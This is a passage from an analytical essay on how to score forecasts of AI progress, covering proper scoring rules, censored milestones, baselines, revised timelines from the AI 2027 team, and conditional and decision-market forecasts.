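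It is also unclear whether the speed-up will keep growing. Cotra pointed out that if ideas get harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

| Link | Status in December 2026 | Measurement that would settle it |
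|---|---|---|
| AI takes over much of the coding at AI companies | Supported | Share of code changes that need no human steering, with one definition for all companies |
| Automated coding makes researchers faster | Supported, but estimates of the size run from 1.3 to 12 times | Randomized trials that give some projects older AI, or none |
| Capabilities improve faster as a result | An acceleration is supported at Anthropic; Google DeepMind reported none in October | Scores for all companies' internal models on tests that no developer has seen |
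| AI, and not extra chips, causes most of the acceleration | Disputed | Monthly experimental compute since early 2024, and what paid for its growth |
| The speed-up feeds on itself | Untested | Whether progress keeps accelerating while compute stays on trend |
| Automated AI research leads quickly to superintelligence | Untested | Progress in fields with little training data, before and after AI research speeds up |

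Companies hold nearly all the data for these measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company allocates its compute. A single snapshot can't show whether experimental compute grew faster than its trend, so the company would have to publish earlier figures as well. Kaplan also released Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training stages, and OpenAI had released its own a month earlier. Loss is harder to game by tuning a model to benchmarks, but it doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds afterwards.

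Some evidence is available without a company's permission. METR's *Notes* records that in April 2026 METR researchers sorted the human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Anyone can see who or what made each improvement, but training a small model on a fixed task is very different from the research that Anthropic redacted.

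## Scoring forecasts of dates, including events that have not happened

Lifland and colleagues forecast in November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, but each also left some probability for 2028, 2035 and never. A fair score has to use all of those probabilities and work even if the milestone hasn't arrived.

### Three ways to score a date

The simplest method picks a deadline and uses the Brier score:

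Brier score = (probability that the event happens by the deadline − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened by the deadline and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The rule is proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.30 if she reports 100%.

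The log score uses the probability that the forecaster gave to the period in which the event happened:

log score = ln(probability of that period)

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares the whole forecast with the outcome:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − o(t))² dt

Here F(t) is the forecast probability that the event has happened by time t, and o(t) changes from 0 to 1 when the event happens. The expression inside the integral is the Brier score for a deadline at t, so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline. With one deadline a year, the integral becomes a sum, called the ranked probability score in *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the guide to the scoringrules software package.

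Suppose two forecasters, X and Y, give the probabilities below, and the event happens in 2029.

| By the end of | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| X's probability | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | |
| X's squared error | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Y's probability | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | |
| Y's squared error | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

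Y wins overall, though X did better on the last two deadlines. A scorer who chose a single deadline after the event could make either one win.

The sum is in years. A forecaster certain of 2027 would have been completely wrong at the end of 2027 and again at the end of 2028, so she would score 2, the number of years she was off. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) therefore describes the CRPS as a generalization of absolute error. X's score of 0.80 is as bad as that of a fully confident forecast that missed by about ten months.

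Y also has the better log score. X gave 2029 a probability of 0.1 (0.8 − 0.7) and Y gave it 0.2, so their scores are −2.30 and −1.61. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* explains differences in log score in terms of betting. Here, someone who bet according to Y's probabilities at prices set by X's would have doubled their money.

The log score and the CRPS treat near misses differently. Suppose an event happens in 2029. One forecaster gave 2029 a 10% chance and 2028 the other 90%, while another gave 2029 the same 10% but put the 90% on 2026. Their log scores are equal, because the log score depends only on the probability given to the actual year. On the CRPS, which here is the sum of squared errors in the cumulative probabilities, the first gets 0.81 and the second 2.43, where lower is better. The CRPS is the better main score for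 AI scenarios, where being a year out is much better than being three years out. The log score is a useful second one because it penalizes overconfidence heavily, giving minus infinity to a forecaster who gave the actual year no chance.

### Events that have not happened yet

On most scoring dates, many of a scenario's milestones will not have happened yet. Statisticians call the date of such a milestone censored, because they know only that it falls after the scoring date. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends.

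If an event has not happened by the scoring date, the log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to "not yet". If X and Y's event has not happened by the end of 2028, X gets ln 0.3, or −1.20, and Y gets ln 0.7, or −0.36. With the CRPS, the scorer adds up the squared errors only up to the scoring date, which gives X 0.75 and Y 0.10.

Interim scores like these favour whoever gave the later dates. Until the event happens, a forecaster who said it was impossible has a perfect score. She risks a terrible score if it does happen, and that risk makes the rule fair on average. Y's lead at the end of 2028 is therefore weak evidence about who will win. When the event happens in 2029, Y's total rises by 0.34 over the last two deadlines and X's by 0.05.

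The cut-off has to apply whether or not the event has happened. In *Countdown Regression*, Avati, Duan and colleagues (2018) proposed a version of the CRPS that stopped at the scoring date if the event had not happened, but otherwise counted later deadlines too. They thought it was proper. Suppose Y's probabilities are her real beliefs and the scoring date is the end of 2028. The 2029 and 2030 deadlines then count only if the event has already happened, in which case the right answer for both is 100%. She can therefore report 100% for both without risking a worse score, although she believes 50% and 70%. In *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) pointed out this flaw and gave an example in which a false forecast scored 1.6 and the true one 3.9, where lower is better. They also proved that the log score with "not yet"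 is proper.

Both repaired scores are proper if the scoring date was fixed in advance. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) shows that if it wasn't, whatever ends the observation must be unrelated to when the event would have happened, given what the forecasters already knew. For the CRPS, the scorer must also weight later deadlines by the chance that scoring would have continued that long, and must not take those chances from the forecast being tested. In the paper's simulations, some methods that took them from that forecast ranked the true forecast last of five.

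AI forecasts could easily break the first condition. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast when milestones would arrive if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slow AI down, nobody will observe those dates. Governments are most likely to step in when a milestone looks close, so the forecasts that go unscored would tend to be early ones that were about to come true. The same thing would happen if a company stopped letting evaluators in just as it automated its research.

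Before the scoring date, probability placed on "later" scores the same as probability placed on "never". Y's remaining 30% might mean the 2030s or never, and her score through the end of 2030 is the same either way. After that, the difference matters a lot. Suppose both forecasters meant "never", and the scorer adds the five deadlines from 2031 to 2035. Each deadline adds 0.01 to X's total and 0.09 to Y's, so X wins with 0.85 to Y's 0.89. If the scorer never stopped, both totals would grow without limit. The last deadline therefore has to be recorded with the forecast, and "never" is better written as "not by 2050" or some other date a scorer can reach.

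These rules already apply to the forecasts for the Automated Coder in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August 2026.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

If there is still no Automated Coder in April 2030, Kokotajlo's log score will be −2.30 and Lifland's about −0.7. If one arrives in September 2027, Kokotajlo will score better, because he put 40% on the ten months around that date, while Lifland spread 40% over 31 months. Kokotajlo therefore gave each month about three times the probability that Lifland did. Neither result would test Lifland's 10% for dates after October 2070.

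### Why credit for landing "within a year" distorts forecasts

Counting a date as correct if it is within a year of the event seems generous. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tried a version of this rule in FluSight, its influenza forecasting contest. Teams gave a probability for each week in which the flu season might peak. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* explains that if the peak came in week 10, the organizers added a team's probabilities for weeks 9 to 11 and took the logarithm of the total.

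Such a rule can reward a forecaster for misreporting her beliefs about AI dates. Suppose she thinks a milestone will come with a new generation of chips in 2027 or, if that disappoints, with the following one in 2029. She gives 40% to each of those years and 20% to 2028. With a tolerance of one year either side, her honest report scores ln 0.6 if the event comes in 2027 or 2029, and a perfect 0 if it comes in 2028. Her expected score is −0.41. If she instead reports that the event is certain to come in 2028, the year she considers least likely of the three, she scores 0 whichever year it comes, because all three fall within the tolerance.

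Teams may not exploit the tolerant score in practice. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S* acknowledges that the score could encourage teams to alter their forecasts, but reports that the teams in one network had not. They still had a practical problem, because most of their models were optimized for the ordinary log score and the combined forecast for the tolerant one. FluSight used the tolerant score until the 2018/19 season. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change to a published critique and the organizers' response.

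Another generous FluSight rule limited the worst possible log score to −10. According to *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, this limit also makes the score improper. A forecaster who can't lose more than 10 points has no reason to distinguish a very unlikely event from an impossible one.

The CRPS gives credit for near misses without these side effects, so a scorer who wants to be lenient about dates can use it. A limit on delay, such as the 24 months suggested earlier, still helps decide whether a late event is the one the scenario predicted, but it shouldn't be used to pool probabilities.

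### Skill against a baseline

A score of 0.44 is hard to judge without knowing how hard the question was. The usual remedy is to compare it with a simple rival:

skill = 1 − (forecast's error ÷ baseline's error)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one that matches the baseline has a skill of 0. Suppose the baseline for X and Y's event gives each of the five years a 20% chance, so that its squared errors add up to 0.60. Y's skill is then 0.27 and X's is −0.33, which means X would have scored better by spreading her probability evenly over the five years.

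Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025. The review gives the starting values, median forecasts and results, which are enough to calculate the median forecasts' skill against the crudest baseline, a forecast of no change.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
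| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.9 |

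The forecasters missed by 20 points on Cybench and by 7 on SWE-bench Verified, but they showed more skill on Cybench because scores there rose much further. They did worst on public concern, where repeating the old figure would have been far more accurate.

Small choices about the baseline can change these results. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best SWE-bench score from 55% to 71.7% around the time of the survey, and some respondents still worked from the lower figure. Measured from 55%, their skill on that question was 0.73. For revenue, "no change" is too easy to beat, since AI companies had been growing fast. A baseline that triples the survey's starting figure predicts $14.1 billion, and the median forecast just beats it, with a skill of 0.12. But the starting figure was out of date, and tripling the true value of about $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which beats the forecasters. The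 $14.1 billion baseline is fairer, because a baseline should use only what forecasters could have known at the time.

The survey also asked for probabilities. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, 65% for the risk from their autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. These three forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to conclude much. Nobody could score a fourth, about persuasion, because OpenAI dropped the category.

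In this survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Accuracy over one year is therefore weak evidence about whose long-range dates to trust.

Todd also scored his own forecasts in his October 2026 review. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd's forecast for 2026 was therefore off by 62 points. A forecast of no change from o3's score of 24% would have been off by 70, so his skill relative to that baseline was about 0.1. Most of the other forecasters on his panel predicted even lower scores. Epoch AI's respondents forecast the same benchmark far more accurately, but over about 12 months instead of 16, and before the steepest part of the rise.

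Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd expected six hours, with a range of roughly five to nine, and considered this on track, though it may prove too low. In April Kokotajlo thought the horizon was doubling every four months, which would take it from three hours that month to 12 by December. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two had passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* gave its leading company $38 billion for September, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd forecast $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, and this was the only one of his forecasts he thought might prove too high.

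The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI solved one in 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance that this would happen by the end of 2027, so his Brier score is 0.93², or 0.86, and his log score is −2.66. A forecaster who had said 50% would have scored 0.25 and −0.69.

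Todd's estimate, which he called "woefully off", was hardly worse than the researchers'. If the yearly chance were constant and the cumulative chance reached 50% by 2054, the cumulative chance by the end of 2027 would be about 7%. Todd's skill against that baseline is almost exactly zero. This is also only one question, and events with a 7% chance should happen about one time in 14. His low forecasts for FrontierMath and a coding benchmark are further evidence that he was too cautious, but they aren't independent. He blames them largely on one mistake, expecting the faster progress that began in 2024 to slow down again. When three misses share a cause, a scorer should treat them as closer to one miss than to three.

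### Forecasters who keep changing their dates

The *AI 2027* team has published new dates every few months. The table combines the dates in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* with those in the team's 2026 updates.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 2028 | 2031 |
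| July or August 2025 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
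| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland moved his date later in mid-2025 after correcting errors in the timelines model and seeing evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. A new timelines model moved it later again in November. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than it had thought. A new Claude model had also impressed Kokotajlo, and he cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. The November change came mostly from METR's findings at Anthropic. As recently as August, Kokotajlo's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher had been the end of 2028.

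Some of this movement may be harmless, because a median moves later whenever time passes and the event doesn't happen. X's median in the earlier example was the end of 2027. If the event hasn't happened by then, her remaining probabilities put the new median in 2029, even though she hasn't changed her mind. But this can't explain much of Kokotajlo's shift of about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, because he had never thought the milestone was likely to arrive within those nine months. Newspapers exaggerated the shift by comparing the team's old most likely year with its new medians.

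To score a sequence of forecasts, the scorer keeps each one in force until the next replaces it, and averages the errors over time. Forecasters then can't earn a good score with a last-minute correction. Medians should be scored by absolute error in years, since a forecaster who wants to keep that error low should report her true median. The next table shows the average errors for the forecasts of Top-Expert-Dominating AI in force from April 2025 to August 2026, for three possible arrival dates. Where the team gave only a year, the calculation uses the middle of that year.

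| If it arrives in | Kokotajlo, as revised | Kokotajlo, first forecast kept | Lifland, as revised | Lifland, first forecast kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Mid-2030 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Mid-2034 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

If the milestone arrives in 2028, Kokotajlo and Lifland would both have scored better by keeping their April 2025 forecasts. Kokotajlo's revisions improve his score if it arrives in 2030, but Lifland's improve his only if it arrives considerably later. Comparing a forecaster's revisions with their first forecast is a good test of whether updating helped, though a scorer needs many questions to tell bad judgement from bad luck.

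Overreaction can show up before the outcome is known. A forecaster who expects to raise her probability next month should raise it today, so nobody should be able to predict the direction of her next revision. One can therefore check her updating by squaring the successive changes in her probability for one event, including the final jump to 0 or 1, and adding up the squares. If she updates correctly, the total should average p × (1 − p), where p is her first forecast.

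Suppose she starts at 40%, drops to 10% and then rises to 60%. The formula gives 0.24. The squares of her first two changes add up to 0.34 (0.09 + 0.25), and the last change will bring the total to 0.50 if the event happens or 0.70 if it doesn't. One sequence like this can be bad luck. If her totals are well above the formula across many questions, she is overreacting to news or her numbers are partly noise. If they are well below it, she changes her mind too little.

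The *AI 2027* team's record can't be tested this way yet, because the team has changed its headline milestone from Top-Expert-Dominating AI to the Automated Coder and then to the Superhuman AI Researcher. The meaning of the dates has changed too. Before August 2026, some of the authors assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, although the team's supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for it. The team could fix both problems by including in every update its probabilities of reaching the same few milestones by the same few year-ends.

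Still, both men moved their dates later several times in a row and then reversed. A run of moves in one direction can mean that a forecaster is taking in old evidence too slowly, and a sharp reversal can mean that the earlier moves went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) worried that some of the forecasters who reacted to METR's report were now going too far, and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought many of these forecasters were making changes they should have made months earlier, since the companies had been describing their faster progress all along.

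The next few updates will help show which complaint better fits the *AI 2027* team. If its probability for a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 soon falls back without much new evidence, the November jump was probably too large. If the probability keeps rising in small steps, each based on evidence the team already had, that would suggest the jump was too small.

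## Scoring conditional claims and causal links

A forecaster can accurately predict when a milestone will happen and still be wrong about what it leads to. The log score can measure these two abilities separately, because the log score of a whole scenario is the sum of a score for its schedule and a score for each causal link.

### Splitting the log score

Suppose Anna and Ben each forecast whether an AI milestone will arrive by the end of 2027 and whether AI research will have sped up by a stated amount when it arrives.

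| | Milestone by the end of 2027 | Speed-up present, if the milestone comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 90% |
| Ben | 30% | 20% |

The milestone comes late, and the speed-up is there. By the chain rule of probability:

P(late and speed-up) = P(late) × P(speed-up given late)

Anna gave this outcome 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, and Ben gave it 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

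ln P(late and speed-up) = ln P(late) + ln P(speed-up given late)

| | Schedule | Link | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | −1.61 | −0.11 | −1.71 |
| Ben | −0.36 | −1.61 | −1.97 |

Anna has the better total because she did much better on the link, although Ben did much better on the date. An official deciding what year a law should take effect should give more weight to Ben. An official drafting a rule that starts whenever the milestone arrives should give more weight to Anna, because that rule doesn't depend on a forecast of the date. The totals are of little use to either official, since they show only that Anna gave the full outcome 1.3 times the probability that Ben did. One result of each kind is thin evidence, so both officials should look for the same pattern over many claims.

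A longer chain splits the same way, with each link scored given everything that happened before it. The scorer therefore needs Anna's probability for the speed-up given a *late* milestone. If a scenario only describes what happens when everything arrives on time, its links can't be scored once the first date slips. The chain rule works in any order, so the writer should fix the order in advance, with causes before effects. The link adds nothing to the total until the milestone arrives.

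The Brier score doesn't split like this. With several possible outcomes, it adds up the squared errors of all their probabilities, including those for branches that never happened. Here there are four outcomes, since the milestone can be on time or late, with or without the speed-up. Suppose Anna also gave the speed-up 90% if the milestone came on time, and Ben gave it 20%. Anna's Brier score is then 1.20 and Ben's is 1.11, so Ben wins, since lower is better. If Anna had said 50% for the on-time branch, her score would have been 0.99 and she would have won. The ranking therefore depends on her forecast for a branch that never happened, whereas her log score is −1.71 either way.

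Among continuous scoring rules that depend only on the probability given to the actual outcome, only the logarithmic rule makes the score for two events together equal the sum of their separate scores, up to a constant. *Entropy-Regularized Inference* (2025) writes this requirement as s(rt) = s(r) + s(t) + C, where r is the probability of the first event, t is the probability of the second given the first, and C is a constant. The rule must be logarithmic because only logarithms turn products into sums in this way.

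Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, proved a related result for markets in which anyone can replace the current forecast and earn the improvement in its score. A bet on a link leaves the probability of the link's condition unchanged under the log rule, but generally changes it under other rules. Suppose the market gives 40% to an on-time milestone, 30% to a late one with the speed-up and 30% to a late one without it. Under the quadratic rule, a trader who bets only on the link, raising the probability of the speed-up given a late milestone from 50% to 79%, also raises the on-time probability to 43%.

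The CRPS is still better for scoring the dates, but its units differ from those of the log scores used for the links, so a scorer should report both without adding them.

### Conditions that never happen

The usual way to score a conditional claim is to ignore it unless its condition occurs. *Quasi Conjunction, Quasi Disjunction, T-norms and T-conorms* (2013) gives the penalty as:

penalty = H × (E − p)²

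H is 1 if the condition occurs and 0 if it doesn't, E is 1 if the effect follows, and p is the forecast. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) allows other proper scoring rules in place of the squared error.

This method is proper as long as the forecaster can't influence whether the condition occurs. Her expected penalty is the probability of the condition times her expected penalty if it occurs. Her report affects only the second factor, so she does best by reporting her true conditional probability.

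However, the incentive is weak when the condition is unlikely. Suppose a condition has a 10% chance of occurring, and a forecaster who believes the effect would follow 20% of the time carelessly writes 50%. This worsens her score by 0.09 on average if the condition occurs, but by only 0.009 on average before she knows whether it will. The scorer also gets little data. If a scenario makes ten claims whose conditions are independent and have a 10% chance each, there is a 35% chance that none of the claims can be scored.

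To stop a writer from using improbable conditions to avoid being scored, the scorer can make her forecast the condition as well, and score that forecast whether or not the condition occurs. If she gives the condition 40% and it doesn't occur, she loses 0.51 on the log score. She can avoid most of that loss by giving it 2%, but then readers can see that she hardly expects the condition to occur. Readers can also add up the probabilities she gives to all her conditions. If the total for ten claims is 1.2, she expects about one of them to be tested.

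The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* makes its forecast conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Read strictly, this condition will never hold, because every company spends some time on safety testing and sales. The team could replace it with a condition that outsiders can check, such as no law or agreement delaying a leading company's next model by more than three months, and publish the probability that it holds.

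### Recent conditional forecasts about AI

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, which it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The main question was whether AI progress would triple in pace, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

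| Median probability of a tripling | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 20% | 8% |
| If AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition cut the gap between the groups from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their forecast of the tripling from 8% to 18%. The experts' median hardly changed. If the superforecasters thought the condition had a 30% chance (an invented figure), they would have to put the tripling at only about 4% without it, because 0.3 × 18% + 0.7 × 3.7% is 8%. Learning whether the condition was met would therefore change their forecast either way. A good result on day-long research tasks would have given either group little new information, since many of them already expected one by 2027.

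The survey also shows how an unclear condition can spoil a comparison. When asked how a tripling would affect society, the experts generally took it to imply artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split on that. The two groups still gave very different probabilities for extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling in a year. They may have disagreed partly about the effects of fast progress and partly about which scenario they were supposed to imagine. METR treated the results as only suggestive because the sample was small. The forecasts can't be scored yet, and METR's later estimate for Anthropic won't make that possible, because it covers a single company and uses a different measure.

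*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger exercise, run between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, gave a probability for each, and then forecast the economy overall and under each scenario. Economists gave the scenarios average probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%, respectively. The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, or 3.5% if AI progress was rapid.

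The survey team checked that each person's scenario probabilities added up to 100% and that their conditional forecasts were consistent with their overall ones. For example, someone who expects 3% growth in one of two scenarios and 4% in the other can't consistently expect 5% overall. The team sent inconsistent answers back for correction, and the corrections changed the group results only slightly. Scenario writers could check their own forecasts the same way in a few minutes.

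Karger and colleagues also separated experts' disagreement about AI capabilities from their disagreement about how those capabilities would affect the economy. For long-run outcomes, the disagreement about economic effects was larger. If that is right, watching AI improve until 2030 will settle less of the argument than many people expect. The most important scores will be for the link between AI and the economy, and they will take longer to obtain.

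### Conditional and causal claims

A forecaster can get a perfect score on a conditional claim without any causal link existing. Suppose 100 companies differ only in how many chips they own, and automated coding has no effect on the speed of their research:

| | Companies | Automate their coding | Research speeds up, automated or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many chips | 50 | 40 | 70% |
| Few chips | 50 | 10 | 20% |

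Of the 50 companies that automate, 30 speed up (28 with many chips and 2 with few). Of the 50 that don't, 15 speed up. The forecast "If a company automates its coding, its research speeds up with probability 60%" is therefore accurate, and the rate for the other companies is only 30%, even though automating made no difference to any company. A forecaster who attributes the speedups to AI and one who attributes them to chips could both say 60% and earn the same score.

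To tell the two forecasters apart, the scorer has to ask a question on which they disagree. One such question is whether, among companies with many chips, those that automate will do better. The first forecaster expects that they will, and the second expects no difference. Asking for a forecast of a randomized trial's result is even better, because random assignment also rules out common causes that nobody thought of.

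Forecasters can also state how much of a change they attribute to AI. In the rapid scenario, the experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, but they attributed only about half of that fall to AI. A reader who attributed all seven points to AI would roughly double the experts' estimate of its effect.

The same problem affects futarchy, a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson that governments adopt whichever policy betting markets expect to work best. The blogger Dynomight objected in *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* that a conditional market gives the probability of an outcome among the cases where the policy is adopted, which isn't the effect of adopting it. For example, people with high vitamin D levels die less often, partly because they are richer and thinner, so a market on their deaths would have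 low prices even if the vitamin did nothing.

Conditional forecasts about policy are most likely to be distorted by what the government learns between the forecast and the decision. Suppose a new AI inspection law has an 80% chance of success if inspectors can detect hidden training runs and 20% if they can't, and the two cases are equally likely. An older approach has a 60% chance either way. If the government will find out whether detection works before deciding, it will pass the law only if it does, so the correct forecast given that the law passes is 80%. But a minister who compares 80% with 60% and passes the law today, without knowing whether detection works, gets a 50% chance of success.

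In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson addresses this by asking for forecasts just before each moment when the government could decide, with "wait" as one of the options. In this example the forecasts would be 50% for passing the law now, 60% for keeping the older approach and 70% for waiting, since waiting leads to 80% half the time and 60% the other half. This removes the distortion only if the government knows nothing that the forecasters don't, but officials deciding AI policy may have seen classified evaluations.

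### Forecasts that guide a decision

A scoring rule that ignores claims whose condition never occurs stops being proper once the forecaster can influence the condition. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in whichever of solar or wind power looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecast is a two-thirds chance for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last expert to report agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. The company pays her only for improving the forecast for the option it picks.

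If she is honest, the company picks wind, and she scores nothing because she had nothing to add about wind. To get credit for what she knows about solar, she can falsely report that wind has no chance. The company then picks solar, the worse investment, and she scores an average of 2/9 of a point under the quadratic rule for correcting the solar forecast.

Chen and colleagues proved that a market of this kind gives strict incentives for honesty only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The company also has to divide each score by that chance, so if it picks solar 5% of the time, solar forecasts count 20 times as much when it does. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question only if each might be marked and those less likely to be marked count for more.

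The drawback is that the company must sometimes choose an option it thinks is worse. It can make this rare, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that small probabilities lead to highly variable rewards and large possible losses for whoever pays them.

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) faces the same difficulty. It proposes giving forecasting models access to the code, training runs and research notes of leading AI companies. The forecasters would estimate, for example, the probability of a biological disaster if a company deployed its model, and high estimates would trigger regulation. This would allow action before a disaster, but if a high estimate stops the deployment, nobody learns whether the estimate was right. A forecaster could therefore raise false alarms without any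 being recorded as errors, and no government should release a model it believes is dangerous just to check a forecast.

### What can replace randomization

Governments can randomize small decisions, such as which companies they inspect first or which teams try a new safeguard, and forecasters can build a track record on those. Nobody will randomize a decision as large as whether to pause AI development, so researchers have proposed several substitutes for randomization in such cases.

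One approach is to keep forecasters uncertain about what will be decided. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), people report simultaneously, without seeing each other's answers, so no one can tell which decision the combined answers will produce. Under certain technical conditions, this uncertainty serves the same purpose as a lottery. Published scenarios don't meet the requirement of independent reporting, because their writers read each other's work.

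Competition can also remove a forecaster's incentive to steer the decision towards an easily predicted option. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) scores two or more forecasters against each other, so that what one gains the others lose. Steering then brings no advantage, because it makes rivals' forecasts more accurate too. The decision-maker can therefore choose the option with the best predicted outcome. This requires well-informed rivals who don't collude, and they may be hard to find for events inside a single AI company.

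A government could also pay an adviser for results. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies an expert whose recommendation the decision-maker always follows. It proves that payments can give the expert strict incentives to reveal the best option and its expected value, but nothing else about what will happen. Extra rewards for accuracy favour predictable options. In one of the paper's examples, the best option has several equally likely outcomes and a bad option has one certain outcome. If there are four equally likely outcomes, an honest expert expects a Brier-type score, where higher is better, of 0.25 for recommending the best option and 1 for recommending the bad one.

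Their solution is to give or sell the expert shares in the outcome. If the price rises with each share, she buys until the next one costs more than she thinks it is worth, which reveals her estimate. A firm can do this with its own stock. A government worried about an AI catastrophe would have more trouble, because such shares would pay the same almost every year, whatever the quality of the advice.

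Many people who write AI scenarios also care which policy is adopted, and would accept a worse score for a better chance of getting the policy they prefer. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) offers scoring rules that keep such experts honest. Chen and colleagues describe these rules as compensating experts for decisions they dislike. Whoever pays this compensation would have to know roughly how much each writer cares, so having writers state their policy views publicly is a more realistic first step.

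Sometimes we want to test whether the decision-makers themselves were well informed. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) models a government that chooses and an opposition that recommends, when the public sees only the results of the government's choices. If both commit at the same time, a scoring rule can identify the better-informed side in the long run. But a government that is trying to win this test may choose badly. With two options, no such rule can guarantee more than half of the best achievable welfare, which is no better than tossing a coin.

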